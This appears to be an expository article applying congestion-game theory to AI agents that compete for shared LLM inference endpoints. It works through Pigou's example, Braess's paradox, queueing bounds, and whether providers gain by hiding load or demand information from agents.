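# Does hiding load information from AI agents that share compute or API capacity reduce the cost of their competition?

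## Why agents that choose for themselves waste shared capacity

AI agents are programs that carry out a task by sending repeated requests to a language model, usually one that runs on somebody else's hardware. An agent can often choose among several destinations for a request, called endpoints, because one provider may run the same model in several regions and several providers may serve the same open-weight model. Requests at the same endpoint share its processors and slow one another down, but an agent that picks the quickest endpoint for its own task ignores the delay it causes others. Economists and traffic engineers have studied this kind of waste since the nineteenth century, mostly on roads, and some have found that users of a crowded system sometimes do worse when they know how crowded it is. A provider might therefore reduce the waste by withholding load information, which is anything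 that indicates how busy the endpoints are or will be.

### The model

In the standard model, a fixed amount of traffic is divided among endpoints. Each endpoint has a latency function ℓ(x), the delay for every request there when the load is x, which never falls as x rises. The total cost is the sum of all requests' delays, C = Σ x·ℓ(x), where the sum runs over the endpoints.

Inference servers slow down under load. *Late but Valuable* (2026) measured one model on one GPU and found that the speed of each request fell from 39 to 18 tokens a second as the number of simultaneous requests rose from one to about fifty. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this effect "the classical congestion externality". An externality is a cost that one party's choice imposes on others without compensation. It also arises within a single batch, the group of requests that a processor advances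 together. According to *Pacing Branch Parallelism in LLM Serving* (2026), when one request splits its work into parallel branches, every request in the batch waits longer for its next token, but only the branching request gets more done.

Game theorists call this a congestion game, in which each player picks one or more resources and the cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and proved that each has at least one pure Nash equilibrium, a set of definite choices from which no player can gain by changing its own. His proof uses the sum ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(n) for an endpoint with n users, totaled over all endpoints. When one agent moves, this total changes by exactly the change in that agent's own latency. Every self-interested move therefore lowers the total, and because there are finitely many arrangements, the moves must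 eventually stop. The proof assumes that agents move one at a time, each with an accurate view of the loads.

Players are atomic if each is large enough to affect congestion, and nonatomic if each is negligibly small, like one car on a motorway. Nonatomic traffic behaves much like a fluid and settles at the Wardrop equilibrium, named after a 1952 paper on road traffic. At this equilibrium, all routes in use have the same delay, and no unused route would be quicker (*When is selfish routing bad?*, 2017). Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, note that such an equilibrium always exists when the latency functions are continuous, and that all equilibria of one network have the same total latency. They add, crediting Friedman, that nobody has to be selfish in the ordinary sense, because routing software that sends traffic down the path with the lowest current latency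 leads to the same equilibrium.

The usual measure of waste is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost a planner could reach by assigning every request. A value of 1 means free choice wastes nothing.

Researchers have begun to apply congestion games to language models. In *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game*, Guo, Bai and Jin (2025) model users who each split their demand for tokens among providers, where a provider's congestion is its total load divided by its capacity. They prove that the users' game has exactly one equilibrium, and they fit the model to traffic from OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests on to many providers, with an R² of about 0.90. The fit is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because the model includes a separately fitted "perceived value" for every provider,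 and these terms can absorb much behaviour unrelated to congestion. *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026) treats users' choice of how to personalise a model as a congestion game on the same kind of shared serving capacity.

### Pigou's example

The simplest case of waste has two endpoints and goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roughgarden, 2002) gives its modern form. Each of, say, a thousand small requests can go to a slow endpoint that always takes 1 second or a fast one that takes x seconds, where x is the share of the requests it carries.

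If any agents use the slow endpoint, x is below 1 and the fast endpoint takes less than a second, so those agents would do better to switch. All the traffic therefore goes to the fast endpoint, which raises the average latency to 1 second. A planner would instead choose x to minimise the average latency, x·x + (1 − x)·1. The derivative, 2x − 1, is zero at x = 1/2, where the average is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 of a second. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3.

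Under the planner's division, half of the requests still take one second and the other half now take half a second, so nobody is worse off. Without enforcement, this division would not last, because any agent on the slow endpoint could halve its delay by switching to the other one.

A request that joins the fast endpoint takes time x itself and also delays all the traffic already there. Total latency on that endpoint is x², which grows at the rate 2x, half from the new request's own delay and half from the delay it adds for others. An agent compares only its own delay, x, with the slow endpoint's latency of 1, while a planner compares 2x with 1 and so stops adding traffic to the fast endpoint at x = 1/2. With a thousand requests on the fast endpoint, a single agent that moved to the slow one would gain nothing but would save the other 999 about a second in total. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated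 Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) traces this explanation, that users do not pay for their external costs, to Dupuit in 1849, well before Pigou.

### How large the waste can get

Pigou's example is the worst case for nonatomic traffic and affine latency, meaning functions of the form ax + b. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the price of anarchy in this setting never exceeds 4/3, however many endpoints or routes there are. Steeper latency functions allow more waste. If the fast endpoint's latency is x¹⁰ instead of x, the equilibrium still puts all the traffic there, with an average latency of 1 second. A planner who moved only 21 per cent of the traffic away would cut the fast endpoint's latency to 0.09 seconds and the average latency to about 0.28 seconds, so the price of anarchy is 3.5. Roughgarden worked out the worst case for several families of latency functions.

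| Latency function of each endpoint | Worst price of anarchy, nonatomic traffic |
|---|---|
| Affine | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 |
| Quadratic | 1.626 |
| Cubic | 1.896 |
| Polynomial of degree p | grows like p / ln p |
| Simple queue, 1/(u − x) | ½ · (1 + √(u / (u − R))) |

In the last row, u is the service rate of the slowest endpoint and R is the most total traffic that can arrive, which must stay below u. The formula describes a queue with one server and random arrivals (M/M/1). The worst case is 1.21 when R is half of u, 2.08 at 90 per cent and 5.5 at 99 per cent. Roughgarden also showed that two parallel links are enough to produce the worst case whenever the family of functions includes the constants. Endpoints that each serve a whole request are parallel links, so this result covers inference, and a more complex network would not raise the bound.

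If the latency functions are unrestricted, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that even then, the total latency of selfish traffic is never more than a planner would incur by routing twice as much traffic through the same network.

These are all worst cases, and the waste in a given system depends on how full it is. In Pigou's example with demand d instead of 1, there is no waste up to d = 1/2, because a planner would also send everything to the fast endpoint. From d = 1 upwards the ratio is d / (d − 1/4), which is 1.14 at d = 2 and 1.05 at d = 5. *On the Price of Anarchy of Highly Congested Nonatomic Network Games* (2016) proves more generally that the price of anarchy tends to 1 as traffic grows, for a class of cost functions that includes the affine ones. The paper also gives counterexamples with other cost functions, including one where the ratio repeatedly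 reaches new highs as traffic grows.

Agents large enough to matter individually can do more damage. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, proved that the price of anarchy for atomic players of equal size with affine latency is 5/2. Their argument takes a few lines when latency equals the number of users. Let n be the number of agents on a resource at equilibrium and o the number the planner would put there. No agent gains by switching to the planner's choice for it, where each resource would have at most n + 1 users. Summing this over all agents gives

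Σ n² ≤ Σ o(n + 1).

For whole numbers, o(n + 1) is never more than n²/3 + 5o²/3. The equilibrium cost Σ n² is therefore at most a third of itself plus 5/3 of the planner's cost, which means it is at most 5/2 times the planner's cost. The bound is tight with as few as three agents, in a game where each agent could use two resources at a cost of 2, but at equilibrium each uses three at a cost of 5.

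Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005), in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, independently reached the 5/2 bound and found a bound of 2.618 for agents of unequal size. For latency of degree d, both pairs of bounds grow roughly like d to the power d, far faster than the d / ln d of nonatomic traffic. Awerbuch and colleagues also showed that the twice-the-traffic guarantee has no counterpart here, because no fixed multiple of the traffic works for all polynomials.

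Atomic games can have both good and bad equilibria, which is why the definition specifies the worst. For example, two agents might each choose between an endpoint whose latency in seconds equals its number of users and another that always takes 2 seconds. If both choose the first, each waits 2 seconds, for a total of 4, and neither gains by switching. If they choose different endpoints, the total is 3 seconds, and again neither gains by switching.

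### Braess's paradox

In Pigou's example, agents overuse an existing endpoint. Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding an option can make every selfish user worse off. *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2010) illustrates this paradox with 18 players who travel from O to D through either A or B. On links O→A and B→D, each player's cost is 10 times the number of players on that link. On links A→D and O→B, it is 210 however many players use them. At equilibrium, nine players take each route, and each player's total cost is 90 + 210 = 300.

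If a free bridge is added from A to B, a player at A can go straight to D at a cost of 210, or cross the bridge and take B→D, which costs 10 times its traffic, or at most 180 with all 18 players on it. The bridge is therefore always the better choice at A, and by the same reasoning O→A is always better than O→B. So all 18 players take O→A→B→D, at a cost of 180 + 0 + 180 = 360 each. No player can lower their cost by switching alone, since the old routes now cost 390.

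A planner could use the bridge to lower the average cost slightly, to about 298, by sending two players over it and eight along each old route. Selfish players use the bridge so much that the average cost rises well above what it was without the bridge.

People in laboratories behave much as the theory predicts. In 2009, Amnon Rapoport and colleagues had groups of 18 play this network for 40 rounds, and on average 14.8 of the 18 took the bridge. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) use that figure as their human benchmark in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*. Gisches and Rapoport then ran a larger network with 180 students in ten groups, in which two free links raise the equilibrium cost from 190 to 240. Half the groups saw everyone's choices and payoffs after each round, and half saw only the traffic and cost on their own route. Aggregate choices converged to the equilibrium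 in both conditions. Hiding information about the rest of the network therefore did not prevent the paradox, but the players knew all the cost functions and had 60 rounds to learn. Gisches and Rapoport say the evidence for the paradox outside the laboratory is mostly anecdotal.

The paradox also requires a particular network layout. Milchtaich's *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* shows that it cannot occur in series-parallel networks, which are built by joining links end to end or side by side. Interchangeable endpoints are side by side, so adding another cannot raise the equilibrium cost. The paradox can occur when an agent's task passes through several services in turn, with cross-connections between them.

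### The question of hidden load

Like the bridge, a load report gives each agent more options, because an agent that knows which endpoint is fast today can change its choice accordingly. But this may not benefit everyone. *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2016) models drivers on parallel roads, some of whom know about incidents. In its model, once enough drivers are well informed, giving accurate information to more of them is "ineffective at best, and otherwise socially harmful".

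To make the question exact, let s stand for the state of the system: which endpoint is degraded, how long the queue is, or how many agents are active. The state is random, with known probabilities. Under full information the provider tells every agent the true s, and the agents settle into the equilibrium for that state. Under no information, also called withholding, they know only the long-run odds, and they settle into one division of traffic that equalises the expected latencies of the endpoints in use. Average the total cost over the states in both cases. The value of ignorance is

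V = (expected total cost with full information) / (expected total cost with no information).

Hiding load information helps when V is above 1 and harms when V is below 1. *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2018) instead divides equilibrium costs by the cost of a planner who knows the state. When demand is uncertain, the choice of optimum affects the answer.

The price of anarchy limits how much hiding load information can help. Uninformed agents cannot do better than a planner who knows the state, because the planner could always copy their division of traffic. Fully informed agents incur at most the planner's cost multiplied by the price of anarchy. So V, the ratio of informed to uninformed cost, can never exceed the price of anarchy. For small agents with affine latency, V is at most 4/3, so hiding load information can save at most a quarter of the cost.

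The possible harm from hiding load information has no such limit. Suppose one of two endpoints answers in 1 second and the other has broken down and takes 100 seconds, and each is equally likely to be the broken one. Informed agents all wait 1 second, while uninformed agents wait 50.5 seconds on average, so V is about 0.02.

The comparison assumes a great many independent users, and AI agents may be far from meeting that assumption. The users in Guo and colleagues' market model are whole applications and enterprise clients. One operator can also run thousands of agents on the same underlying model, all with the same tendencies in how they choose.

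It also assumes that agents who receive no report still know how likely congestion is. A driver learns over years how often a bridge is jammed, but an agent that started a minute ago and will shut down within an hour may have no history to learn from.

Rosenthal's argument that choices settle assumes that agents improve their position one at a time. If thousands of agents read the same report and all move to the endpoint that was idle a moment ago, it will no longer be idle when they arrive. Even the 18 human players on the Braess network kept switching routes, and the switching declined only slowly.

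Finally, the total cost counts only delay. In Guo and colleagues' work, users also weigh price and the perceived quality of each provider. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* mentions OpenAI's Batch API, which charges half price for requests that can wait up to 24 hours, so an agent that takes the discount is putting price ahead of latency.

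## What load information an inference provider can hide

Inference capacity became scarce in early 2026 because the use of AI agents grew rapidly, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Traffic on OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March, and the hourly price of an Nvidia Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months. Anthropic's API was up for 98.95 per cent of the 90 days to 8 April, so it was down for almost 23 hours. The usual standard for cloud providers, 99.99 per cent, would allow 13 minutes. The founder of the software company Retool told the Journal that he preferred Anthropic's model but had moved to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept going down.

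New hardware takes a long time to arrive, so providers have a reason to get more out of the hardware they have. Withholding load information would cost them little, but they can withhold only the information they control. Agents also learn about load from the delays they experience, which depend on how a server responds to traffic.

### How an inference server slows down

A server handles each request in two phases. In prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, which determines the time to the first token of the answer. In decode it produces the answer one token at a time. Processing requests together in batches makes this efficient. In measurements from *Late but Valuable*, fifty simultaneous requests together produced about 23 times as many tokens as one request alone.

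As a server nears saturation, its memory fills up, larger batches stop raising its output, and new requests have to queue. In *The Price of Anarchy in Disaggregated Inference*, Georgiou (2026) models latency as roughly linear under light load, plus a term d/(s − n)^β that grows without bound as the number of requests n approaches the saturation point s. Georgiou tested models with 70 and 340 billion parameters on a cluster of Nvidia B200 chips, and latency for both began to climb steeply somewhere between 64 and 128 simultaneous requests. Well below that level, an extra request barely delays the others, so agents' selfish choices waste little and a provider has little to gain by hiding load.

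Some providers run prefill and decode on separate pools of chips, so an endpoint can have a long prefill queue while its decode chips are idle. An agent that sends long documents and requests short answers mostly loads the prefill pool, while one that sends short prompts and requests long answers mostly loads the decode pool. A single load figure for the endpoint would be wrong for at least one of them.

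### The waste with parallel queues

In the simple queue, average latency is 1/(u − x) for a service rate u and a load x. This model leaves out batching but has the same steep rise in latency near capacity. For an endpoint that serves 10 requests a second, average latency is 0.2 seconds at a load of 5 requests a second, 1 second at 9 and 10 seconds at 9.9.

Suppose a second endpoint serves 4 requests a second, and 6 requests arrive each second in total. If they all go to the fast endpoint, each takes 1/(10 − 6) = 0.25 seconds. A request sent to the idle slow endpoint would also take 1/4 = 0.25 seconds, so no agent gains by switching and this is the equilibrium. The total delay is 6 × 0.25 = 1.50 seconds for every second of operation.

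A planner would send about 5.1 requests a second to the fast endpoint and 0.9 to the slow one. The latencies become 0.20 and 0.32 seconds, the total falls to 1.33, and the price of anarchy is 1.50/1.33 = 1.13. In Pigou's example the planner's division made nobody worse off, but here the requests on the slow endpoint take longer than they did at equilibrium. The total still falls because, at a load of 6, one more request a second on the fast endpoint would take 0.25 seconds itself and add 0.375 seconds to the others' combined delay. On the idle slow endpoint, it would also take 0.25 seconds but would delay no other requests.

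The ratio changes with demand:

| Requests per second | Total delay at equilibrium | Total delay under a planner | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| 9 | 3.60 | 3.33 | 1.08 |
| 12 | 12.00 | 11.32 | 1.06 |
| 13.5 | 54.00 | 51.30 | 1.05 |

The ratio is highest at 6 requests a second, where the fast endpoint is crowded and the slow one is still empty. Since the value of ignorance cannot exceed the price of anarchy, hiding the level of demand from agents who choose between these two endpoints could reduce delay by at most 11 per cent, whatever the pattern of demand. At 13.5 requests a second the limit is about 5 per cent. When both endpoints are nearly full, most of the delay comes from the lack of capacity, and dividing traffic better removes little of it.

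Selfish routing can waste much more with other sets of endpoints. Haviv and Roughgarden (2006) proved in *The Price of Anarchy in an Exponential Multi-Server* that the price of anarchy for such parallel queues never exceeds the number of endpoints the planner would use. The bound holds even when the endpoints are almost full, where Roughgarden's earlier formula for queues gives no useful limit. Their proof begins with the case where the planner and the selfish agents use the same m endpoints. In that case, the price of anarchy falls as demand rises, so it is highest at the lowest demand at which selfish agents use all m. At that demand, the worst mix of speeds is one fast endpoint and m − 1 equally slow ones, for which the price of anarchy is at most m.

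The bound is tight. Suppose the fast endpoint can serve 1,001.1 requests a second, a slow one can serve 1.1, and 1,000 requests arrive each second. All of them go to the fast endpoint, where each takes 1/1.1 = 0.91 seconds, so their total latency is 909 seconds. If a planner moves one request a second to the slow endpoint, that request takes 10 seconds, but the latency of the other 999 drops to 0.48 seconds each and the total falls to about 486. The price of anarchy is therefore at least 1.87, close to the limit of 2 for two endpoints.

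Haviv and Roughgarden also note that the price of anarchy is 1 when all the servers are equally fast. A provider with identical regions would therefore have no waste from competition to remove, and making agents' choices less accurate could only hurt it. In their model, agents know the average delay at each endpoint but never see a queue. Agents who see the current queue can avoid a temporary backlog, and these ratios don't include that benefit.

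Georgiou expects the price of anarchy to grow without limit as servers saturate. An index of routing waste did rise sharply on the test cluster, but it is not calibrated to the true optimum. Georgiou also notes that when the prefill pool saturates first, most of the growth comes from a shortage of prefill capacity, which choosing different servers cannot fix.

### Cached prefixes

An agent usually resends its whole conversation at every step. A server that handled the previous step may still hold the results of processing that text, known as a cached prefix, and can skip most of the prefill. A different server would have to process the whole text. Two agents can therefore face different delays at the same server under the same load, which breaks the rule that the delay at a resource depends only on how many players use it.

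Georgiou writes an agent's cost as the server's congestion delay minus a benefit for cached text, and concludes that Rosenthal's argument no longer applies in general. But it still applies if each agent's cache benefits are fixed. The time an agent loses by leaving its cached server can then be treated as a fixed delay on a link that only that agent uses. This makes the game an ordinary congestion game, in which agents that switch servers to lower their own costs eventually stop switching.

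In practice the benefits are not fixed. Other agents' requests can push an agent's text out of the cache, or put it there if they begin with the same instructions. A request without cached text also takes more of the server's time, so ten agents with cached conversations slow a server less than ten new arrivals. Providers' terms suggest the difference is large. The Chinese company DeepSeek charges 0.05 yuan per million cached input tokens for its V4 Flash model at off-peak times and 1.5 yuan, thirty times as much, for uncached ones, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Anthropic's *Rate limits* states that cached input does not count towards its default input limits, so a customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute and 80 per cent of its input cached can send 10 million a minute.

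Caching also weakens the effect of load reports. An agent halfway through a long task will stay with its server unless waiting there takes longer than reprocessing the conversation elsewhere, so a report of a slightly shorter queue at another endpoint would not make it switch. Routers that favour servers with cached text can also crowd a few servers. Georgiou built a controller that gives less weight to caches once the servers saturate. In the saturated phase of a test with the larger model, it cut the 99th-percentile time to first token from 28.3 to 5.9 seconds, but the cluster's throughput also fell by 36 per cent.

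### What agents can see today

A provider's router has data on the queue and cache of each server behind an address, but agents do not. The response headers that OpenAI and Anthropic document do not include queue length or total demand. Agents using these companies' APIs therefore currently get closer to no load information than to full information, though they still receive several partial signals.

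The headers on an ordinary response describe the customer's own quota. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists the remaining requests and tokens and the time until the limit resets, and Anthropic's headers are similar. Anthropic warns that its limits are "not guaranteed minimums", so an agent with its full quota left can still find the server overloaded. Either company could drop these headers without hiding much about total load. The headers matter more to a customer with many agents, because both companies apply limits to whole organisations, and each agent can tell from the shrinking quota how busy the others are.

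Error codes carry more information about load. Anthropic's *Errors* distinguishes error 429, which means the account has reached its own limit, from error 529, which can occur when traffic is high across all users. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between a 429 error called `slow_down`, for a customer whose traffic has grown too quickly, and a 503 error called `server_is_overloaded`. On some endpoints OpenAI previously returned the same code for both, so agents there could not tell whether their own traffic or other customers' traffic had caused the error. A provider could merge the codes, but it cannot hide the refusal itself. An agent that does not know the cause may slow down when it should send its requests elsewhere, or the reverse.

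An overload error may come with a Retry-After header, which gives the minimum number of seconds to wait. OpenAI sends it with only some errors, so agents already have to manage without it at times by following their own retry schedules. For example, Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, retries up to ten times at growing intervals. A provider could also give each agent a different waiting time, which would make the header a private signal, one that may differ between agents.

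Providers publish status pages, which they could withhold entirely, but these pages give only coarse information. OpenAI reports availability in aggregate across all customer tiers, models and error types, according to a note under its status-page incident report *Elevated API Errors on text-davinci-003* (2023). Heavy load may not count as an incident at all. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude error messages* states that "capacity constraints are not outages".

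Marketplaces publish the most detailed figures. OpenRouter's *List all endpoints for a model* describes a feed that gives each endpoint's time to first token and throughput over the last 30 minutes, both as percentiles, and its uptime over the last five minutes, 30 minutes and day. The uptime figure excludes requests that hit a rate limit, so an endpoint can reject many requests and still show 100 per cent uptime. OpenRouter already withholds the latency figures from anyone who has not logged in, and could withhold them from everybody. Providers have less control, because OpenRouter tracks response times itself, according to its *Uptime Optimization*, and a provider could prevent this only by no longer serving OpenRouter's customers.

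OpenRouter could hide these figures from agents and still use them in its own routing. By default, it moves providers with significant outages in the last 30 seconds to the back of the line and divides requests among the rest mainly by price, weighting each provider by one over its price squared. A provider that charges $1 is therefore nine times as likely to come first as one that charges $3. A customer who asks for the lowest latency or highest throughput turns off this balancing and behaves like the selfish agents in Pigou's example. Requests that include tools, as agents' requests often do, follow a separate default that ranks providers by the quality of their tool calls.

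Prices and usage limits can reveal when a provider expects to be busy. In August, DeepSeek (2026) introduced peak and off-peak prices for its API, with the off-peak rate 50 per cent lower. Internet Info Agency reported that the peak hours are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time. For two weeks in the spring, Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) doubled usage quotas outside six stated hours on weekdays. A provider must publish such a schedule if it expects agents to shift their work in response. But a fixed schedule reveals only the usual pattern, so the provider can still hide an unexpected surge or lull.

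No provider can hide response times from an agent, because the agent can time its own requests. OpenAI reports each request's processing time in a header, but removing the header would not prevent this. If an agent knows that an endpoint can serve 10 requests a second and its own requests take 0.25 seconds on average, it can solve 1/(10 − x) = 0.25 to find that the load, x, is 6 requests a second. Real estimates are rougher, since response times also vary with the length of the prompt and answer. To make a quiet endpoint look busy, the provider would have to hold back finished answers, which would add the kind of delay it was trying to reduce.

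## Hiding how many agents are competing

A provider can count the agents sending it requests, but each agent sees only its own traffic, so total demand is one of the easiest kinds of load information to withhold. Game theorists have reached opposite conclusions about whether withholding it helps, because they make different assumptions about how agents behave when they do not know how many others are competing and about how sharply latency rises near capacity.

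### Agents who know the odds

In *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand*, Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues (2023) study small agents that minimise their expected latency, knowing how often each level of demand occurs but not the current level. Their opening example has two endpoints. One takes x seconds when it carries traffic x, and the other always takes 5/6 of a second. Demand is 1 or 1/2 with equal probability.

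Suppose the provider announces the demand. When demand is 1/2, all agents use the first endpoint and wait half a second, so the total wait is 1/4. When demand is 1, agents fill the first endpoint until its latency reaches 5/6 of a second, and the remaining sixth of the traffic goes to the other endpoint. Everyone waits 5/6 of a second, so the total wait is 5/6. The expected total is (1/4 + 5/6)/2 = 0.542.

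If the provider says nothing, each agent still knows that it is active. Twice as many agents are active at high demand as at low demand, so an active agent should put the probability of high demand at 2/3. If every agent used the first endpoint, its expected latency would be 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, the same as at the other endpoint, so no agent would gain by switching. The expected total latency is then (1/4 + 1)/2 = 0.625.

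Hiding demand therefore raises the cost by 15 per cent, and the value of ignorance is 0.87. The whole increase occurs when demand is high, because uninformed agents then all use the first endpoint and wait a full second. When demand is low, they behave exactly as informed agents would.

### What the planner knows

When demand varies, the price of anarchy depends on whether the planner can see it. In this example, a planner who sees demand would put 5/12 of a unit on the first endpoint at either demand level, for an expected total of 0.451. A planner who does not see demand has to fix the shares in advance and does best by sending half of whatever arrives to each endpoint, for an expected total of 0.469.

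| | Cost | Ratio to a planner who sees demand | Ratio to a planner who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand revealed | 0.542 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| Demand hidden | 0.625 | 1.38 | 1.33 |

The last ratio is exactly 4/3, the worst possible value for small agents with affine latency and known demand. The two values match because, if a share y of the traffic uses the first endpoint regardless of demand, the expected total is 5/8 × (y² + 1 − y), which is 5/8 of the total latency in Pigou's example.

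Correa, Hoeksma and Schröder (2019) proved in *Network congestion games are robust to variable demand* that this bound holds in general. If agents know the odds of each demand level and the planner does not see demand either, the usual limits on the price of anarchy still apply, including 4/3 for affine latency. The proof relies on the fact that, at equilibrium, no agent expects to gain by switching to the endpoint the planner would have assigned to it. Let x be an endpoint's equilibrium load and y its load under the planner, and suppose its latency is a times its load. The equilibrium cost, which is ax² summed over endpoints and averaged over demand levels, is then at most the same sum with axy in place of ax². Each axy is at most ax²/4 + ay², because the difference is a(x/2 − y)², which is never negative. The equilibrium cost is therefore at most a quarter of itself plus the planner's cost,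 which means it is at most 4/3 of the planner's cost. Adding a constant term to the latency does not change the result.

The argument fails for a planner who adjusts to demand. An agent who does not know the demand can compare its choice only with one fixed alternative, so the argument requires the planner's assignment to be fixed too. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2019), in *Price of Anarchy in Bernoulli Congestion Games with Affine Costs*, consider it fairer to compare the agents with a planner who has the same uncertainty. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2025) distinguish "ordinary" from "prophet" planning in the title of the journal version, *Ordinary and Prophet Planning Under Uncertainty in Bernoulli Congestion Games*.

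A provider deciding whether to publish demand can see it, so the fixed planner is the wrong standard for that decision. The 4/3 bound applies whether or not agents know the demand, but this doesn't show that hiding demand is harmless. Correa and colleagues give an example, using Pigou's endpoints with latencies x and 1, where uninformed agents do far worse than a planner who sees demand. In one version, there are 100 groups of agents with 0.1 units of traffic each. Only one group is active in 999 cases out of 1,000. In the remaining case, all of them are active, and demand jumps from 0.1 to 10.

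Informed agents would wait 0.1 seconds in normal times and 1 second in a surge, for an expected total wait of 0.020, close to the planner's 0.0197. An uninformed agent that is active should put the chance of a surge at about 1 in 11. At those odds the first endpoint still looks worth using, so nearly all agents use it even in a surge, and then wait about 10 seconds. Their expected total wait is 0.110, more than five times that of informed agents. With more groups and rarer, larger surges, this ratio grows without limit.

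An agent would underestimate surges even more if it ignored that its own activity is a sign of higher demand. Correa and colleagues attribute a more pessimistic result by Wang, Doan and Chen to this, because agents in that model use the overall distribution of demand instead of the distribution that active agents face.

The example also depends on all the groups becoming active together. Cominetti and colleagues instead study agents that are active independently, each with probability at most p. The agents are atomic, meaning that each one's load is too large to neglect, and the planner does not know who is active. With affine latency, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 if p is no more than 1/4, which is the same worst-case guarantee as for negligibly small agents. The bound rises to 5/3 at p = 1/2 and to 5/2 at p = 1, where every agent is always active.

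According to Cominetti and colleagues, Roughgarden showed that when agents participate independently, the 5/2 bound holds even relative to a planner who sees which agents are active. Informed agents cannot achieve a lower cost than that planner, so hiding demand from independent agents can multiply the cost by at most 2.5. In a large population, agents can also predict independent demand fairly well without being told. If each of 10,000 agents is active a tenth of the time, about 1,000 are active at once, with a standard deviation of 30. Surges with a common cause, such as an outage at a rival provider, are much harder for agents to anticipate.

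Agents may also not know how much traffic the others will send. *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework* (2012) extends the known bounds for atomic agents of unequal size to this case. The worst-case guarantee is the same whether or not agents know each other's demands, so a provider cannot use it to decide whether to reveal them.

### When revealing demand is always best

Griesbach and colleagues study small agents who share one origin and one destination, with affine latency. They prove that revealing demand is optimal for every choice of affine latencies and every distribution of demand if and only if the network is series-parallel (links joined only end to end or side by side). In such a network, no other public signal does better, even a partial or randomised one. Parallel endpoints form a series-parallel network, as does a two-stage task in which an agent can combine any first-stage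 service with any second-stage service.

A substitution in one of their proofs helps to explain the theorem. With affine latency, uninformed agents divide themselves exactly as they would if demand were certain to be

D = E[d²] / E[d],

where d is the random demand and E denotes its average. D is the demand that the average request encounters, and it exceeds average demand because most requests arrive at busy times. In the opening example it is (5/8)/(3/4) = 5/6.

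Let L(d) be the equilibrium latency when agents know that demand is d. The average latency of a request is L(D) when demand is hidden, and the average of L(d) over all requests when it is revealed. If L is concave, so that latency rises more and more slowly as demand grows, the average of L(d) is never more than L(D), and revealing demand is at least as good as hiding it.

On parallel endpoints with affine latency, L is always concave. Latency rises with demand, and each time it gets high enough to make another endpoint worth using, extra traffic spreads over more endpoints and latency rises more slowly. No endpoint drops out of use as demand grows, so the rise never speeds up again.

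In other networks, agents can stop using a route as demand grows. Griesbach and colleagues' counterexample is a Braess network, which can be pictured as two chains of tools. The first chain has a service whose latency equals its load, followed by one that always takes 0.5 seconds. The second chain has the same two kinds of service in the opposite order. A converter that takes 0.05 seconds lets an agent cross from the middle of the first chain to the middle of the second, avoiding both 0.5-second services. Demand is 0.4 or 1 with equal probability.

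At a demand of 0.4, all agents use the converter and wait 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.85 seconds. Between demands of 0.45 and 0.9, latency stays at 0.95 seconds, because each increase in demand also moves agents off the converter route, where each of them loads two congested services. Above 0.9, nobody uses the converter and latency rises again. At a demand of 1, agents split evenly between the two chains and wait 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 second, while the converter route would take 1.05. Because L levels off and then rises again, it is not concave.

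In this network, D is 0.83, which lies on the level stretch. The expected total is 0.670 with demand revealed and 0.665 with demand hidden, so hiding demand lowers it by 0.7 per cent. A partial signal lowers it to 0.655, which is 2.2 per cent below the total with demand revealed. The provider announces "busy" whenever demand is 1 and half the time when it is 0.4. For agents who hear "busy", D is then exactly 0.9, where the level stretch ends. The proof of the theorem relies on the fact that every network that is not series-parallel contains a copy of this one.

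Such cases may be rare in practice. Griesbach and colleagues tested six road networks, including Sioux Falls and several districts of Berlin, with 40 pairs of start and destination in each. None of the networks is series-parallel, yet revealing demand was optimal for every pair in five of them and for 98 per cent of pairs in the sixth. Hiding demand led to total latency only 0.4 to 0.6 per cent higher than under the best signal. However, the original road data use a latency function that grows with the fourth power of traffic, and the study replaced it with a linear one, which favours disclosure.

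Hiding demand can help even on parallel endpoints when latency functions are curved. Suppose two endpoints have latencies of 2x and 1 + x² seconds, where x is the endpoint's traffic, and demand is 1/2 four-fifths of the time and 2 the rest of the time. When demand is low, informed agents all use the first endpoint and wait 1 second. When it is high, they divide equally and wait 2 seconds, so the expected total waiting time is 1.2. Uninformed agents always send about 44 per cent of their traffic to the second endpoint. This lowers the total from 0.5 to 0.39 when demand is low and raises it from 4 to 4.08 when demand is high. The expected total falls to 1.125, which is 6 per cent lower.

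Delay in a queue also rises along a curve as load grows, but that alone does not make hiding demand worthwhile. In the earlier example of two endpoints that serve 10 and 4 requests a second, hiding demand could save at most 11 per cent. Yet it increases delay in both of the following cases, even though agents know the odds. If demand is equally likely to be 3 or 9 requests a second, hiding it raises total delay from 2.01 to 2.12, or by 5 per cent. If demand is equally likely to be 6 or 12, hiding it raises total delay from 6.75 to 6.88, or by 2 per cent.

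### Agents who prepare for the worst

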